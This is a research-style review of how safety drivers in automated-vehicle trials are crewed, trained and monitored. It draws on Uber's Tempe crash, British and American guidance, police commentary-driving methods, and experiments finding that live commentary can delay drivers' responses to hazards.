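*Remote operation of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Kalaiyarasan, Simpson and colleagues, 2021) reports that two people usually travel in each test vehicle in Britain. It calls the second person a test assistant and, based on job descriptions, lists their duties as watching the software, starting and stopping recordings, marking data and telling the safety driver about the car's surroundings. Some American job adverts describe teams whose members alternate between the driver's seat and the data work. Swapping shortens each person's spell of watching the road, which ought to help with the vigilance decrement, but the car has to stop for each swap.

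A shouted warning from a second person would have made the Tempe crash less severe, but it would probably not have prevented it. Suppose a passenger had needed one second to notice the pedestrian once the road straightened and half a second to shout, and the driver had then needed 1.5 seconds to look up, understand and brake. The brakes would have come on about 0.9 seconds before impact, the same as after the two-second glance at a tablet. A colleague would have been more useful several minutes earlier, by making the driver feel awkward about watching television.

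This means a second person can help without being a perfect lookout, but a company shouldn't count them as a full second observer if they spend the drive on a laptop. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in every car. The person in the driver's seat only had to monitor the road and take over when needed, while the passenger tagged events and also monitored the road. The passenger's two duties conflict, as the lone driver's did, but when the passenger looks at the tablet, the driver should still be watching the road.

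The risk is that each person assumes the other is watching. A driver may relax, expecting a colleague to speak up, and the colleague may hesitate to correct the person in charge. Conversation can also drift to topics unrelated to driving. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's limit on conversation would prevent this, but crew members who talk less have less chance to notice each other's lapses.

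TRL reduced the confusion over responsibility by writing down who could stop the trial and when. In Greenwich, a software engineer sat behind the safety driver and steward, and all three were to decide whether to suspend a session using criteria agreed in advance, so they would not have to argue about whether a problem was serious enough. This was an expensive arrangement for a route of less than a mile with a 5 mph speed limit. TRL's summary describes a safety plan and gives no results on how well the three worked together.

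Uber added training in how the two crew members should communicate. It also installed a camera that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away from the road for several seconds. Taking the tablet away from the driver makes this monitoring easier. A driver with no screen duties has few good reasons to keep looking at the console, so the supervisor doesn't have to work out which glances were part of the job.

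The second person might not need to be in the car. Kalaiyarasan and colleagues were studying how to move both jobs to a remote location. They cite tests that found two-way delays of 75 to 100 milliseconds on 4G mobile networks. This delay wouldn't matter for logging, because software can correct the time stamp. Even for a spoken warning, it would add only about two metres of travel at 45 mph, much less than the car travels while a person notices the hazard and finds the words. But a remote colleague sees only what the cameras show and can lose the connection, and drivers may more easily forget that the colleague is there.

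### What official guidance says about extra duties

The UK government tells companies to consider using more than one safety driver, and a back-up driver to prevent fatigue, but doesn't require either. Its guidance doesn't ban the person at the controls from logging data. However, it points out that the law against drivers viewing a screen still applies when the automation is on, except for information relevant to the journey, such as routing. That exception clearly covers a map, but it is much harder to apply to a tablet for labelling software errors, so a company that wants its driver to use one should get legal advice.

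The same code asks companies to monitor drivers' awareness and record any distraction or inattention. This would address a failure at Uber in Tempe, where the camera was running but managers seldom looked at the footage. A company could also use the records to check its own logging procedure. If drivers look away for longer after certain kinds of event, the company can change how they record those events.

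BSI, the British standards body, publishes a more detailed guide, *Safety operators in automated vehicle testing and trialling* (PAS 1884). It covers the responsibilities, selection and training of safety drivers, including handovers, hazards and the criteria for abandoning a test. It excludes the role of the test engineer, whether in the vehicle or remote. This makes it less useful for deciding who should log data, because it covers only one of the two people who might do it.

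Other countries have been more explicit about the second role. Kalaiyarasan and colleagues found that guidance from Belgium and the Isle of Man described a test assistant who helps the safety driver, for example by monitoring the displays and other road users. In the United States, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's rule gives the driver the most protection from other work, because it makes safe operation the driver's only responsibility. Read strictly, the rule would prevent the driver from tagging events while the car was moving.

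Arizona had no comparable requirement when the crash happened. Companies could test with a person on board without applying to the state or explaining how that person would stay attentive. The NTSB recommended that the state require an application with a plan for managing inattentive drivers, and have experts review it before granting a permit. Uber's review after the crash, which the NTSB summarises, recommended researching better ways to keep drivers vigilant and testing any change to the tablet before introducing it across the fleet. If Uber had followed the recommendation on testing in 2017, it would have had to check whether one person with the new tablet could do the work of two.

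In Britain, a company would normally make that argument in a safety case, a document that sets out the evidence that a trial is safe. BSI has been revising its guidance on these documents, and ISHN's *BSI makes PAS 1881 2026 update draft available for public consultation* reports that the draft includes case studies and more detail on what a safety case should contain. A safety case for a one-person crew should include how long the driver looks away to log an event, measured with the automation on, and what happens if a pedestrian steps out during that glance.

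## Training drivers with spoken commentary: the police method

British police forces have long used commentary driving to teach their drivers to look further ahead. The trainee comments aloud to an instructor, in the hope that the habit of looking ahead will last after the commentary stops. If it does, a company could train its safety drivers this way and still let them work in silence.

### How police drivers learn commentary

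The Metropolitan Police opened a driving school at Hendon, in London, in 1934, and three years later appointed the racing driver Lord Cottenham to train its instructors. He taught an ordered routine for approaching any hazard, covering the car's position, speed and gear. According to the Roadcraft website, the routine cut the force's accident rate by more than two-thirds. That figure reflects a whole system of driving, of which commentary is at most a part, and the only comparison is with the force's own earlier accident rate.

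Cottenham's notes became *Roadcraft*, first published in 1955 and still the police driver's handbook. The Home Office's *Roadcraft* (1974) tells drivers to base every plan on what they can see, what they can't see and what could reasonably happen next. Much of its advice is about small clues. Passengers gathering on the platform of a bus suggest that the bus is about to stop, and a cyclist who glances over one shoulder may be about to swerve. Palmer's *Can I see you?* (2021) explains that later editions call such inferences "observation links". Civilians learn the same approach. *Planning Your Drive* (2017), by Kent IAM, a local group of advanced drivers, sets out the same three points.

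In a commentary, drivers say the answers aloud and add what they are going to do. A police driver coming up behind a bus on a high street might say, "Bus stopped ahead, people getting off. I can't see past the front of it. Someone may cross. Checking my mirror, slowing down, moving out." Saying this takes about nine seconds, and a car at 25 mph covers 100 metres in that time. Drivers therefore have to look well ahead to give a commentary, which is much of the reason for teaching it.

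The best description of how instructors teach commentary comes from *Situational judgement in driver training and assessment* (Helman, 2008), a review TRL carried out when the agency responsible for Britain's driving test was considering commentary for learners. Helman interviewed two police instructors and collected questionnaires from 11 trainees. Police drivers did not learn commentary on the basic course. They started it in the second week of the next course, which lasted four weeks and covered emergency driving.

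The instructors taught commentary in stages. Trainees first described the routine for starting the car and general conditions such as the weather. Later they added the direction of the road, then junctions, and so on. Instructors sometimes asked questions to direct attention to a particular part of the scene, and some forces taught trainees to scan from far to near so that they would see hazards early. Trainees worked in threes, taking turns at the wheel. For two weeks, each practised for about 40 minutes a day and listened to the others for about twice as long. The instructors said this was enough for most people to master commentary. If they trained five days a week, it amounted to roughly seven hours of speaking and 13 of listening.

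Commentary also lets the instructor hear what a trainee is thinking. A driver who slows down behind the bus may have thought about hidden pedestrians, or may just be copying the car in front. But instructors can't assume that a trainee who doesn't mention something has missed it. Helman points out that people often act on things they can't easily put into words, and their explanations can be plausible but wrong. A driver who moves over to see around a bend might say afterwards that they were avoiding parked cars. Police instructors did not formally mark the commentary, and a company that used it to pass or fail safety drivers would risk rejecting drivers who observe well but have trouble describing what they see.

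The trainees rated the difficulty of commentary at 3.9 out of 5 when they started and 2.1 after some practice. They said the hardest part was deciding what to leave out. Only one of the 11 said their driving had suffered, but the instructors had noticed trainees slowing down, stalling, hesitating or choosing the wrong gear. They had also noticed that commentary sometimes changed the driving of even advanced drivers. The instructors' account is probably more reliable, because they were watching the driving while the trainees were busy talking.

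The civilian advanced-driving charity IAM RoadSmart calls commentary "spoken thought". Commentary is optional in its ordinary advanced test and compulsory for the higher grade, F1rst.

Helman concluded that learners should not give a commentary while they are in control of a car, and suggested that they do it afterwards or while someone else drives. While the automation is on, a safety driver isn't driving the car, so they can't stall or pick the wrong gear. But Helman was also worried that talking slows people's recognition of hazards, which would matter just as much to someone who is only watching.

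### What the training experiments found

The experiment closest to real driving used a simulator. In *Commentary training improves responsiveness to hazards in a driving simulator* (2010), Crundall, Andrews and colleagues had learner drivers complete a route with nine hazards, trained some of them in commentary, and then compared their driving with an untrained control group's. The trained learners had fewer crashes, slowed down sooner when approaching hazards and pressed the brake earlier. The untrained learners drove as if the hazards had surprised them. The training helped more with some types of hazard than with others.

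This result is valuable because the researchers measured braking and crashes, whereas most studies in this field measure button presses. But the learners controlled their own speed, so some of the benefit may have come from approaching risky places more slowly, which a safety driver can't do without taking over.

Isler, Starkey and Williamson (2009), in *Video-based road commentary training improves hazard perception of young drivers*, used video instead. They tested 24 New Zealand drivers aged 18 or 19, who watched video of traffic from the driver's viewpoint and clicked a mouse whenever they saw a hazard that would need action. At the same time, they kept a moving dot inside a square as a substitute for steering. Eight drivers then watched 12 more clips while giving a running commentary on the hazards. Of the 16 controls, eight watched the same clips without speaking and eight watched television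 adverts with the sound off.

Before the training, the two groups spotted similar shares of the hazards. Afterwards, the trained drivers spotted 77.2% and the controls 62.5%, and the trained drivers did no worse at following the dot. The trained drivers' score rose by only about four percentage points, because the second set of clips was apparently harder. Eight experienced drivers also had the training, and their score fell from 87.5% to 75.0%. Since all the experienced drivers were trained, the study can't show whether the training helped them.

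The results for response time are less clear. Isler and colleagues give two different averages for the trained young drivers after training, 7.66 seconds in one comparison and 6.83 in another. Only the lower figure supports their conclusion that the trained group responded faster than the controls.

*The effects of road commentary training on novice drivers' visual search behaviour* (Cantwell, Isler and Starkey, 2013), a small follow-up with 20 learners, used a training sequence that a company could easily copy. Trainees first heard an expert's commentary on a busy street, then gave their own on the same street. On a second road, they spoke first and heard the expert afterwards. They then commented on 12 clips by themselves. In the test that followed, they identified 84.9% of hazards, while learners who had only watched the clips identified 63.9%.

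Cantwell and colleagues also tracked where people looked, and found that the trained learners concentrated on more areas of the scene, including parked cars near schools and the central strips of busy streets. They did not look at the mirrors significantly more often, but nobody had told them to watch for hazards there. The shuttle drivers in Linköping missed more than half of the required looks to the rear, and commentary training seems unlikely to correct that habit unless the instructor specifically asks about the mirrors.

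### Listening or speaking

Trainees may not need to speak much. Wetton, Hill and Horswill (2013), in *Are what happens next exercises and self-generated commentaries useful additions*, gave 233 novice drivers one of four video courses or an unrelated placebo. The first course used an expert's commentary, and the second added practice at giving a commentary. The third consisted of "what happens next" exercises, in which the video stops just before a hazard and the viewer predicts what is coming. The fourth combined all of these.

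All four courses helped, according to the summary in *Proactive Listening to a Training Commentary improves Hazard Prediction*, by Castro, Ventsislavova and colleagues. The combined course helped most and the prediction exercises alone helped least. Having trainees give their own commentary as well as listen to the expert's did not significantly improve their response times. So a company that only wants drivers to recognize hazards faster could start with recordings of a good safety driver's commentary and skip the speaking practice. Speaking would still help the instructor find out what a trainee overlooks.

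Castro and colleagues tested the effect of listening to commentary without giving any. Their 121 drivers in Spain included learners, recently qualified drivers and people with years of experience. Some of the qualified drivers were on a course for people who had lost their licences. Everyone watched 16 clips that stopped just before a hazard, then answered questions about what the hazard was, where it was and what would happen next. The trained group then spent eight minutes watching the full clips while an expert's voice directed their attention. All types of driver benefited from the training when tested on 16 new clips. The training was especially useful for hazards that appeared abruptly, while practice alone also improved scores on hazards that developed gradually.

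The result for experienced drivers is encouraging because companies are unlikely to put learners in test cars. But the trained group also saw how each clip ended, so some of the benefit may have come from finding out whether their predictions were right. They wrote their answers after the screen had gone black, with no time pressure, so the answers show that they understood the scene but not how quickly they would have braked.

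Castro and colleagues also describe work by Horswill and others in which trainees heard recorded commentary from an instructor, who explained what he was looking at and how to anticipate hazards. Hazard training led both novice and older drivers to slow down more when approaching hazards. The evidence on police drivers is much weaker, because the instructors and trainees in Helman's study gave only their opinions about commentary, and nobody measured whether it made the trainees quicker to notice hazards.

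Most of these experiments tested people after the training, when they were no longer giving a commentary. Cantwell's learners clicked a mouse, and Castro's drivers wrote down their answers. Isler's participants did speak during the test, but only to name each hazard *after* clicking on it, so speaking couldn't delay the timed response. Young, Chapman and Crundall (2014) point out in *Producing a commentary slows concurrent hazard perception responses* that the studies that found benefits from commentary training had not tested people during live commentary. Those studies support using commentary in a training course, but they don't show whether safety drivers should talk on shift.

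### Whether the talking itself helps

The trained groups also had more to do than the control groups. They had to search every clip for something to mention, while the controls in the New Zealand studies could watch passively. The training may have worked because it made people search, and any other active exercise might have done the same.

Isler and colleagues' two control groups partly address this objection. The people who had watched traffic did no better than those who had watched adverts, so seeing more roads doesn't explain the gain. But neither group searched for hazards as actively as the people giving a commentary. A better control group would search just as actively but respond by pressing a button. When the 2014 team later ran an experiment with an engaged control group, they found no lasting benefit from commentary.

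Even if active searching is what helps, commentary is still an easy way for a company to make trainees search, and it lets an instructor hear what they find. But the company could reasonably let trainees who are shy, or who don't share a first language with the instructor, pause a video and point at the hazard instead. The police instructors Helman interviewed named self-consciousness as one of the main obstacles to learning commentary.

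Training may also make people more likely to call things hazards without making them better at telling which ones are dangerous. Isler and colleagues discuss an earlier study by Wallis and Horswill, which found that trained drivers responded to more hazards, and sooner, than untrained novices, but that the two groups were equally good at judging how hazardous a scene was. The training seems to have lowered the level of danger at which people responded.

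That change is probably good for a new driver, who loses little by slowing down unnecessarily. For a safety driver, it could mean more needless takeovers, which interrupt the test and may involve sharp braking in front of other traffic. Isler and colleagues discarded clicks that did not match a real hazard, so their scores can't show whether the trained group also clicked more often when there was no hazard.

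### How long the benefits last

In Wetton and colleagues' study, the effects of all four courses had shrunk considerably after one week, and only the effect of the combined course was still significant. Chapman, Underwood and Roberts, cited by Isler and colleagues, combined commentary with training in anticipation and visual search, and found changes in young drivers' eye movements both on real roads and on video. Some of the changes on video were still measurable three to six months later, though a change in gaze doesn't guarantee a faster response.

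Evidence on crashes is scarcer. Helman describes a study by Gregersen in which learner drivers whose training included commentary had more crashes than a control group in their first year and fewer in their second. Gregersen suggested that the new drivers were at first too busy controlling the car to use what they had learned. If so, safety drivers should have less trouble applying the training, since they are experienced and the automation does the steering. But commentary was only one part of the training, so it may not have caused either difference.

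The longest-running study tested hazard training without commentary. Kuipers, Mulder and Voskes (2026), in *Training for the unexpected*, analysed data on 2,372 people who had learned to drive in the Netherlands with the help of simulators between 2008 and 2023. Some had taken about four hours of hazard training, in which they first practised where to look, with immediate feedback, and then drove through scenarios where a hidden hazard could lead to a virtual crash.

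The trained students seemed to do better while they were learning. They needed about 39 hours of on-road lessons, compared with 43 for the others, and 64% passed their driving test at the first attempt, compared with 52%. The difference disappeared after they got their licences. In their first year of driving alone, 10% of the trained group and 9% of the others reported an accident, and the two groups reported similar numbers of errors and violations.

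This doesn't prove that the training had no effect on safety. The accident figures cover only 124 trained drivers and 462 others, so the study could easily have missed even a halving of the accident rate. The groups were also not random, because whether students got the training depended on which simulator they used, and some of the untrained students had learned before the full course existed. Kuipers works for Green Dino, the simulator company that introduced the training and supplied the data. This is a reason to be cautious about the better test results, but it makes the disappointing result after licensing more believable.

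Kuipers and colleagues suggest that hazard training teaches people where to look but doesn't change how much risk they choose to take when driving alone. If so, the training would suit safety drivers better than new motorists, because a safety driver's employer sets the rules and can review video of every shift. That makes the job more like the supervised stage, when the Dutch students appeared to benefit. The comparison fails if nobody reviews the video, as happened at Uber before the Tempe crash.

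Palmer cites research suggesting that hazard perception training and testing could account for an 11% fall in collisions in the UK, where a video test has been part of the theory exam since 2002. This estimate is more hopeful than the Dutch one, but all new UK drivers had to take the test and may have prepared for it in many ways, so it is weak evidence about the effect of commentary in particular.

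This evidence favours short, repeated sessions over a single course at the start of the job, but it doesn't show how often to repeat them. A company could test its drivers with new clips after a week, a month and three months, and schedule the refresher for when their scores begin to fall. Daily work may not maintain the skill, since a safety driver who overlooks a pedestrian usually gets no feedback unless the car also fails to detect them.

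### Changing the plan for a driver who supervises

Research offers little direct guidance on training people to supervise automated cars. *Hazard Perception in Driving* (Cao, Samuel and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 69 studies and concluded that the long-term effects of training and the challenges posed by partially automated cars both still needed research. Police training has begun to cover some of the technology. The November 2025 edition of *Roadcraft* has a new chapter on driver-assistance systems, according to *Latest handbooks set ‘gold standard’ in police driver and rider training* (Jacques, 2025).

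Safety drivers can use the first half of a police commentary almost unchanged, because they also have to notice what is visible, what is hidden and what might happen. The plan at the end has to be different, because a police driver says "slowing down" and then slows the car. A safety driver should instead say what the car ought to do and when they will take over if it doesn't. Behind the bus, they might say, "Someone may cross. The car should be slowing by the bollard. If it isn't, I'll brake."

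Choosing the bollard in advance matters because there is little time to decide later. A car travelling at 30 mph towards a stopped queue of traffic has to start braking about 45 metres away to stop gently, slowing by 2 metres per second every second. A safety driver who takes one second to get the brakes on, and then brakes firmly, needs about 26 metres. That leaves 19 metres, or 1.4 seconds, to notice that the car isn't slowing and decide to act. A driver who has already chosen a point on the road only has to notice that the car has reached it.

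The takeover point must also fit the employer's rules on whether to wait or take over promptly. During training, the instructor can ask where the trainee would brake, then check the answer against the car's recorded speed and distance. If the trainee's point leaves too little room, they can discuss it with the car parked. If no driver would have enough room after waiting as the company instructs, the instruction is flawed.

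Trainees can practise most of this before they sit at the controls. They could begin with recordings from the company's own test cars, stopping each one before the car's mistake, predicting what happens next, and then watching the rest with an experienced safety driver's commentary. This would combine the two methods that worked best together in Wetton and colleagues' study. Including many clips in which the car looks slow to react but copes well would also help. Otherwise, trainees might learn that every pause in the video means the car is about to fail, and take over too readily on the road.

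After that, a trainee could give a commentary from the passenger seat while a qualified safety driver supervises the car. This follows Helman's advice to practise while someone else is responsible for the driving. The trainee could then move to the driver's seat on a closed track, where staff can make the car miss a planned stop without endangering anyone.

People tend to mention more when they aren't driving. Helman describes a study by Hughes and Cole in which people who watched a film of a route mentioned 76% more vehicles than people who drove it. A safety driver in training may therefore be tempted to describe everything they see. The instructor should teach them to leave out parked cars and distant traffic that don't affect the plan, and to stop talking as soon as the car does something unexpected.

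If drivers will not give commentary on the job, they should not give it in the final test. The trainee would supervise a simulated drive in which the car occasionally fails to respond to a hazard, and the instructor would record missed failures, unnecessary takeovers and the time taken to brake. A company needs this test because some trainees who give fluent commentaries may do badly when they have to act, and it could not identify them from their commentaries alone.

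## What it costs to speak continuously while watching for hazards

A company that trains its safety drivers with commentary must also decide whether they should keep talking on shift. The training studies can't settle this, because almost all of them tested people after they had stopped giving a commentary. Three psychologists in Nottingham, England, tested people while they were giving one, and found that talking can make people slower to respond to hazards and more likely to miss them.

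### Full and clipped commentary

In 2014, Young and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, one group watched a video with an example commentary, then gave their own while taking a hazard perception test. The control group had no commentary training and took the test in silence. The people who talked took significantly longer to respond to hazards.

In the second experiment, participants who gave a short, clipped commentary did no better than those who gave a full one, and both groups were slower and less accurate than people who stayed silent. This suggests that a company can't make continuous commentary safe just by keeping the phrases short. A driver who says "parked van, maybe a child" still has to find the van, judge it and imagine the child. But even the clipped commentary covered the whole drive, so the result doesn't show that an occasional hazard call-out would impair drivers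 as much.

Eye tracking showed that the talkers had shorter fixations (the moments when the eyes rest on one spot), but they first looked at the hazards about as early as the silent group. The delay therefore seems to have arisen after they looked, while they were working out what they saw or deciding to respond. A supervisor who checked only a video of a safety driver's eyes would probably miss this delay.

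The experiments' one important weakness was that only the talkers had heard the example commentary, so either that training or the talking could have caused the delay.

### Separating the training from the talking

Young, Crundall and Chapman (2017), in *Commentary driver training*, randomly assigned 48 drivers to four groups. Everyone first watched a 30-minute film of a drive, half with an experienced commentary driver talking over it and half with the sound off. Everyone pressed a key whenever they saw a hazard, so those watching without sound also had to search the road.

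Everyone then took three hazard perception tests, each with ten hazards in about seven minutes of video. Two groups, one from each kind of training, stayed silent in all three tests. The other two gave a commentary during the first two tests and were silent in the third.

| Group | Film | Tests 1 and 2 | Test 3 | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, silent | With expert commentary | Silent | Silent | Spotted more hazards than the untrained silent group, but only in test 1 |
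| Trained, speaking | With expert commentary | Live commentary | Silent | Spotted fewer hazards than the untrained speakers, and responded later, in tests 1 and 2 |
| Untrained, silent | Sound off | Silent | Silent | Comparison group |
| Untrained, speaking | Sound off | Live commentary | Silent | No cost found |

The trained speakers took about 400 milliseconds longer to respond to hazards while giving a commentary. Practice during the first test did not reduce the delay in the second. In the third test, when everyone was silent, the four groups performed about equally well.

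Surprisingly, commentary did not impair people who had never heard an example and had only a brief instruction to keep talking and to say what they could see, what might happen and what they would do. But this result is less secure than the impairment in trained speakers, which appeared in both of the 2014 experiments. Only 12 people gave an untrained commentary. The main statistical comparisons were between trained and untrained speakers, and Young and colleagues don't report a separate test of untrained speakers against untrained silent drivers. The results show that untrained commentary did less harm than trained commentary, but they are weaker evidence that it did no harm.

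The group of trained speakers was also small, with only nine people left in the main analysis after the researchers excluded some participants for ignoring instructions or pressing the key too often.

Early key presses probably don't explain the trained speakers' result. A press counted only if it came within a set period, so the scoring might have penalised trained speakers who predicted a hazard early and pressed too soon. But the researchers had used an earlier experiment to check when people could first recognise each hazard, and had moved some of the start times forward. The trained silent group had also heard the same expert, and did better than the untrained silent group in the first test.

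The experiment also weakens the case for commentary as training. Apart from that advantage in the first test, the trained silent group did no better than people who had searched the same film for hazards without hearing the expert, and was never significantly faster. In earlier studies, such as Cantwell and colleagues', the control group had only watched. Giving a commentary in the first two tests didn't improve performance in the third either, although having to press a key at the same time may have stopped people from learning much.

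Young and colleagues conclude that watching actively is what matters, with or without commentary. Their study had enough participants to detect a large benefit from training but could easily have missed a small one. All the participants had held a licence for at least a year, so learners might gain more.

### How far the car travels during the delay

In 400 milliseconds, a car travels 8 metres at 45 mph, about the speed of the Uber car in Tempe, and 11.6 metres at 65 mph. A driver who braked as firmly as in the earlier 30 mph example, but reacted 400 milliseconds too late to stop in time, would hit the obstacle at about 24 mph if travelling at 45 mph and about 29 mph if travelling at 65 mph.

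These figures assume that every response was equally late, which may not be true. When someone missed a hazard, Young and colleagues entered the longest response time that would have counted as correct, so their average combines late responses with misses. If, for example, each miss added four seconds to that hazard's response time, one extra miss in ten hazards would raise the average by 400 milliseconds, even if the other nine responses were no slower.

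The researchers don't say how much of the delay came from missed hazards. This matters because a driver who reacts slightly late to every hazard will have some worse collisions, while one who usually reacts promptly but sometimes misses a hazard completely won't brake for it at all.

Some of the delay may also have come from people describing the hazard, such as "pedestrian stepping out", before pressing the key. Nobody analysed recordings of the commentaries, so it isn't clear how often this happened. A safety driver could likewise speak before braking. Police commentary ends with the driver's plan, and a driver who has learned to state the whole plan aloud might finish doing so before acting on it.

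A key press also leaves out the safety driver's judgement of whether the car is responding. If talking slows that judgement as well, the total delay could exceed 400 milliseconds. But a trained driver might brake by reflex and lose less time than a student deciding whether something counts as a hazard.

### Why commentary might interfere

Speaking takes effort even when the subject is easy, because the speaker has to decide what to say, find the words, put them in order and check that they come out correctly. Suzuki, Suzuki and Uehara (2025), in *Talking-associated cognitive loads degrade the quality of gaze behavior*, asked people to move their eyes as quickly and accurately as possible from a central point to a target off to one side. People took longer to start the movement, complete it and settle on the target when they were talking, but not when they were listening to audio clips.

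However, slow eye movements can't fully explain the Nottingham results. In 2014, speakers looked at the hazards as early as silent people did. In 2017, speakers looked later in the second test but not in the first, although the trained speakers responded late in both. Discover Magazine's *Talking, But Not Listening, Linked to Slow Eye Movements* reports that Suzuki and colleagues accept there may be other causes, since someone who is talking may brake late even while staring at the brake lights of the car in front. They also say it is unclear whether the talking itself or the thinking behind it causes the delay.

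An experiment in *The Crosstalk Hypothesis* (Bergen, Medeiros-Ward and colleagues, 2013) suggests that having to think about what to say delays braking. In a simulator, 93 people followed another car while listening to statements and saying whether each was true. In the easiest condition, they only had to say "true" or "false" when told to. The car in front began braking half a second before the end of each key statement. Drivers braked later when they had to judge a statement than when they just said the word.

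About half of the drivers answered only "true" or "false", while the rest repeated the whole statement or corrected it. The two groups' driving did not differ significantly. Like the result for clipped commentary, this suggests that using fewer words may do little to improve driving. But the car in front braked before the driver had started to answer, so the experiment is weaker evidence about hazards that appear while someone is mid-sentence.

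What a driver talks about may matter too. A commentary is mostly about where things are, and *Talking and driving* (2011) reports that verbal tasks about space impaired visual attention more than other verbal tasks. In Bergen and colleagues' experiment, statements about visible things, such as the colour of the letters on a stop sign, made drivers follow at a greater distance than abstract statements did. The drivers may have found it harder to keep the right gap, or deliberately left more room.

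These effects might partly explain why questions about the road scene did not help the students in Mishler and Chen's study. Besides drawing their eyes to the wrong place, talking about the scene may have competed with watching it. Talking about the road may be no less distracting than talking about something else.

Having to talk without pausing could make it even harder to watch for hazards. In simulator tasks of following a moving target, people do worst as they prepare and begin to speak, and improve as they keep talking. A driver who can choose when to speak can wait until the road is quiet, but one giving a continuous commentary has to start a new phrase every few seconds, whatever the traffic.

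But continuous speech alone doesn't explain why only the trained speakers did worse, because the untrained speakers were also asked to talk without stopping. Their fixations shortened too, which suggests that they spoke about as much. Young and colleagues therefore suspect that prediction made the difference. The trained speakers had heard an expert say what might happen next and may have tried to do the same, while the untrained speakers may mostly have described what they saw. This is a guess, because the untrained speakers were also asked to predict and nobody checked whether they did.

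Trying to imitate the expert may also have distracted the trained speakers, who had half an hour of fluent commentary to remember and match. The untrained speakers had no model to follow. If imitation was the problem, the distraction might fade once drivers developed their own way of speaking. Any difficulty caused by prediction might persist, because drivers would still have to work out what could happen at each new junction.

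The 2017 experiment also changed how the researchers interpreted shorter fixations. In 2014, they took them as a sign that commentary made people search the road more actively. In 2017, fixations shortened for everyone who was talking, trained or not, and the difference disappeared when they stopped. In the second test, a speaker's first look at a hazard lasted about 0.34 seconds on average, compared with 0.42 seconds for silent drivers. Young and colleagues now attribute the shorter fixations to the effort of speaking. Total time looking at the hazards did not differ significantly, so the speakers were not simply neglecting them.

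Commentary did not make people look more widely from side to side either. This is discouraging for a company that hopes commentary will correct missed sideways looks like those Ahlström and colleagues recorded among shuttle drivers in Linköping.

### Thinking aloud in cars and cockpits

Thinking aloud is less demanding than commentary because people say what they are looking at or thinking as it comes to mind, without having to fill every silence or predict what will happen. Researchers use it to study how people think, so they need to know whether it changes the behaviour they are observing. Crundall and Underwood (1997) tested this in *Concurrent verbalisation during drivers' visual search and hazard perception*. According to Young and colleagues' summary, thinking aloud affected neither drivers' eye movements nor their responses to hazards.

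For a company that wants to hear what its safety drivers are noticing, thinking aloud therefore looks safer than police-style commentary. But one experiment that found no effect can't rule out a small one. The company would also learn less from thinking aloud, because a driver who says "bus, people getting off" has not said whether the car should slow down.

People thinking aloud also tend to leave things out when they get busy. In *Think Aloud Protocol Applied in Naturalistic Driving for Driving Rules Generation*, a study on real roads, researchers had to use the video to fill in the transcripts where the driver had not mentioned obvious actions, and sometimes had to guess what the driver had intended.

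A driver who stops talking to keep up with the driving is making the right choice, but a supervisor who hears the silence can't tell whether the driver is dealing with a difficult junction or has stopped paying attention. Muddled commentary can be just as hard to interpret. Researchers at the University of Illinois found in a simulator that driving impairs people's language skills, so it may only mean that the road is busy. A company that scored its drivers on fluency would encourage them to put the commentary ahead of the driving.

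Studies of pilots also give mixed results. In *Demands on cognitive processing*, Earl, Mavin and Soo (2017) compared what pilots said during simulated flights with what they said afterwards. They concluded that telling people to think aloud during complex tasks may, under some conditions, interfere with those tasks and compromise safety. This was a case study, so it shows a possible risk but not how common it is.

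Flight Safety Foundation's *Talking It Out* describes an experiment in which thirty South Korean fighter pilots flew six simulated scenarios designed to disorient them. Half were told to immediately say aloud what they read on their instruments, and these pilots kept better control of the aircraft than the rest.

The difference may lie in what the pilots had to say. A disoriented pilot may trust a false sense of balance over the instruments, and reading the instruments aloud makes the pilot look at them. The pilot also knows where to look and doesn't have to decide what is worth mentioning. A safety driver could similarly read out whether the automation is on. Searching a street for hazards to describe is much more open-ended, and closer to the complex tasks that worried Earl and colleagues.

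Some drivers already have to give a live commentary. Young and colleagues note that New Zealand requires one in its full licence test. During a police pursuit in Britain, the passenger should describe the risks to the control room, but an officer driving alone may have to do it. Young and colleagues call for research on how this affects lone police drivers, and they advise against practising commentary on the road without an expert.

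A test crew could divide the work as the police do. If a company wants a record of what happened on the road, the passenger could give the commentary while the safety driver listens. Suzuki and colleagues' results suggest that listening would interfere less than speaking, at least with eye movements. But the passenger would probably spot hazards more slowly, and the driver might start to rely on the passenger's choice of what to mention.

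### When the silent driver is bored

The Nottingham experiments compared talking with alert silence, but a silent safety driver may not be alert late in a shift. The 2017 participants were 20 years old on average and had held a licence for an average of two and a half years. They saw a hazard about every 40 seconds, and all three tests together took about 20 minutes of video. They had little time to become underloaded, so commentary had little chance to help. After three uneventful hours in a test car, a safety driver may be daydreaming, and talking might then restore their attention.

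On speed alone, preventing the ordinary vigilance decrement doesn't seem worth a 400-millisecond delay. Mishler and Chen's students slowed by only about 80 milliseconds, so even if commentary had prevented all of that slowing, it would have added five times as much delay as it removed. The students also missed more as time went on, which is a better reason to use commentary. But commentary also caused people to miss hazards in the Nottingham tests, and nobody knows which effect would be larger on a long drive.

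Commentary may be worth the added delay if silence leads to long lapses. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lapse delays a driver's response by five seconds, and that commentary prevents every lapse but adds 400 milliseconds to every response. Commentary would then reduce the average delay if the silent driver was inattentive more than 8% of the time. The driver in Tempe looked down 34% of the time, well above that threshold. But she was already ignoring a rule about phones, so she might have ignored a rule about commentary too. A camera that detects long glances away from the road could also address the problem without requiring commentary.

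Another point in favour of commentary is that drivers may get better at it with practice. The speakers in the 2017 experiment gave a commentary for about 14 minutes altogether, whereas Helman's police trainees had around seven hours of practice. The speakers didn't improve between two short tests, but that is weak evidence about a driver with months of experience. Still, Helman's instructors had sometimes seen an effect even on advanced drivers, so a company shouldn't assume that practice removes all the drawbacks.

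Young and colleagues add that people in real cars may compensate by slowing down or by putting driving ahead of talking. A safety driver can't slow the car without taking over, but can stop talking if the procedure allows it. However, a driver who may stop talking whenever the road gets busy is no longer giving a continuous commentary in the police sense.

Hours of talking might also tire the driver. If watching uses up attention, as one theory of the vigilance decrement holds, talking for a whole shift could make the decrement worse. Atchley and colleagues' study doesn't settle this, because its late talkers talked for only ten minutes.

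No published study appears to have compared silent and talking supervisors of an automated car after hours in which little has happened. Mishler and Chen came closest, but they used a few short questions instead of a commentary, and tested drivers for less than an hour. The evidence that talking interferes with watching for hazards comes from direct measurements, but not of bored safety drivers, and the benefit for those drivers is still a hypothesis. A company therefore has little basis for requiring continuous commentary throughout a shift. It has a better case for letting drivers talk when they feel their attention slipping, as Waymo does, provided they can also say that they need a break.

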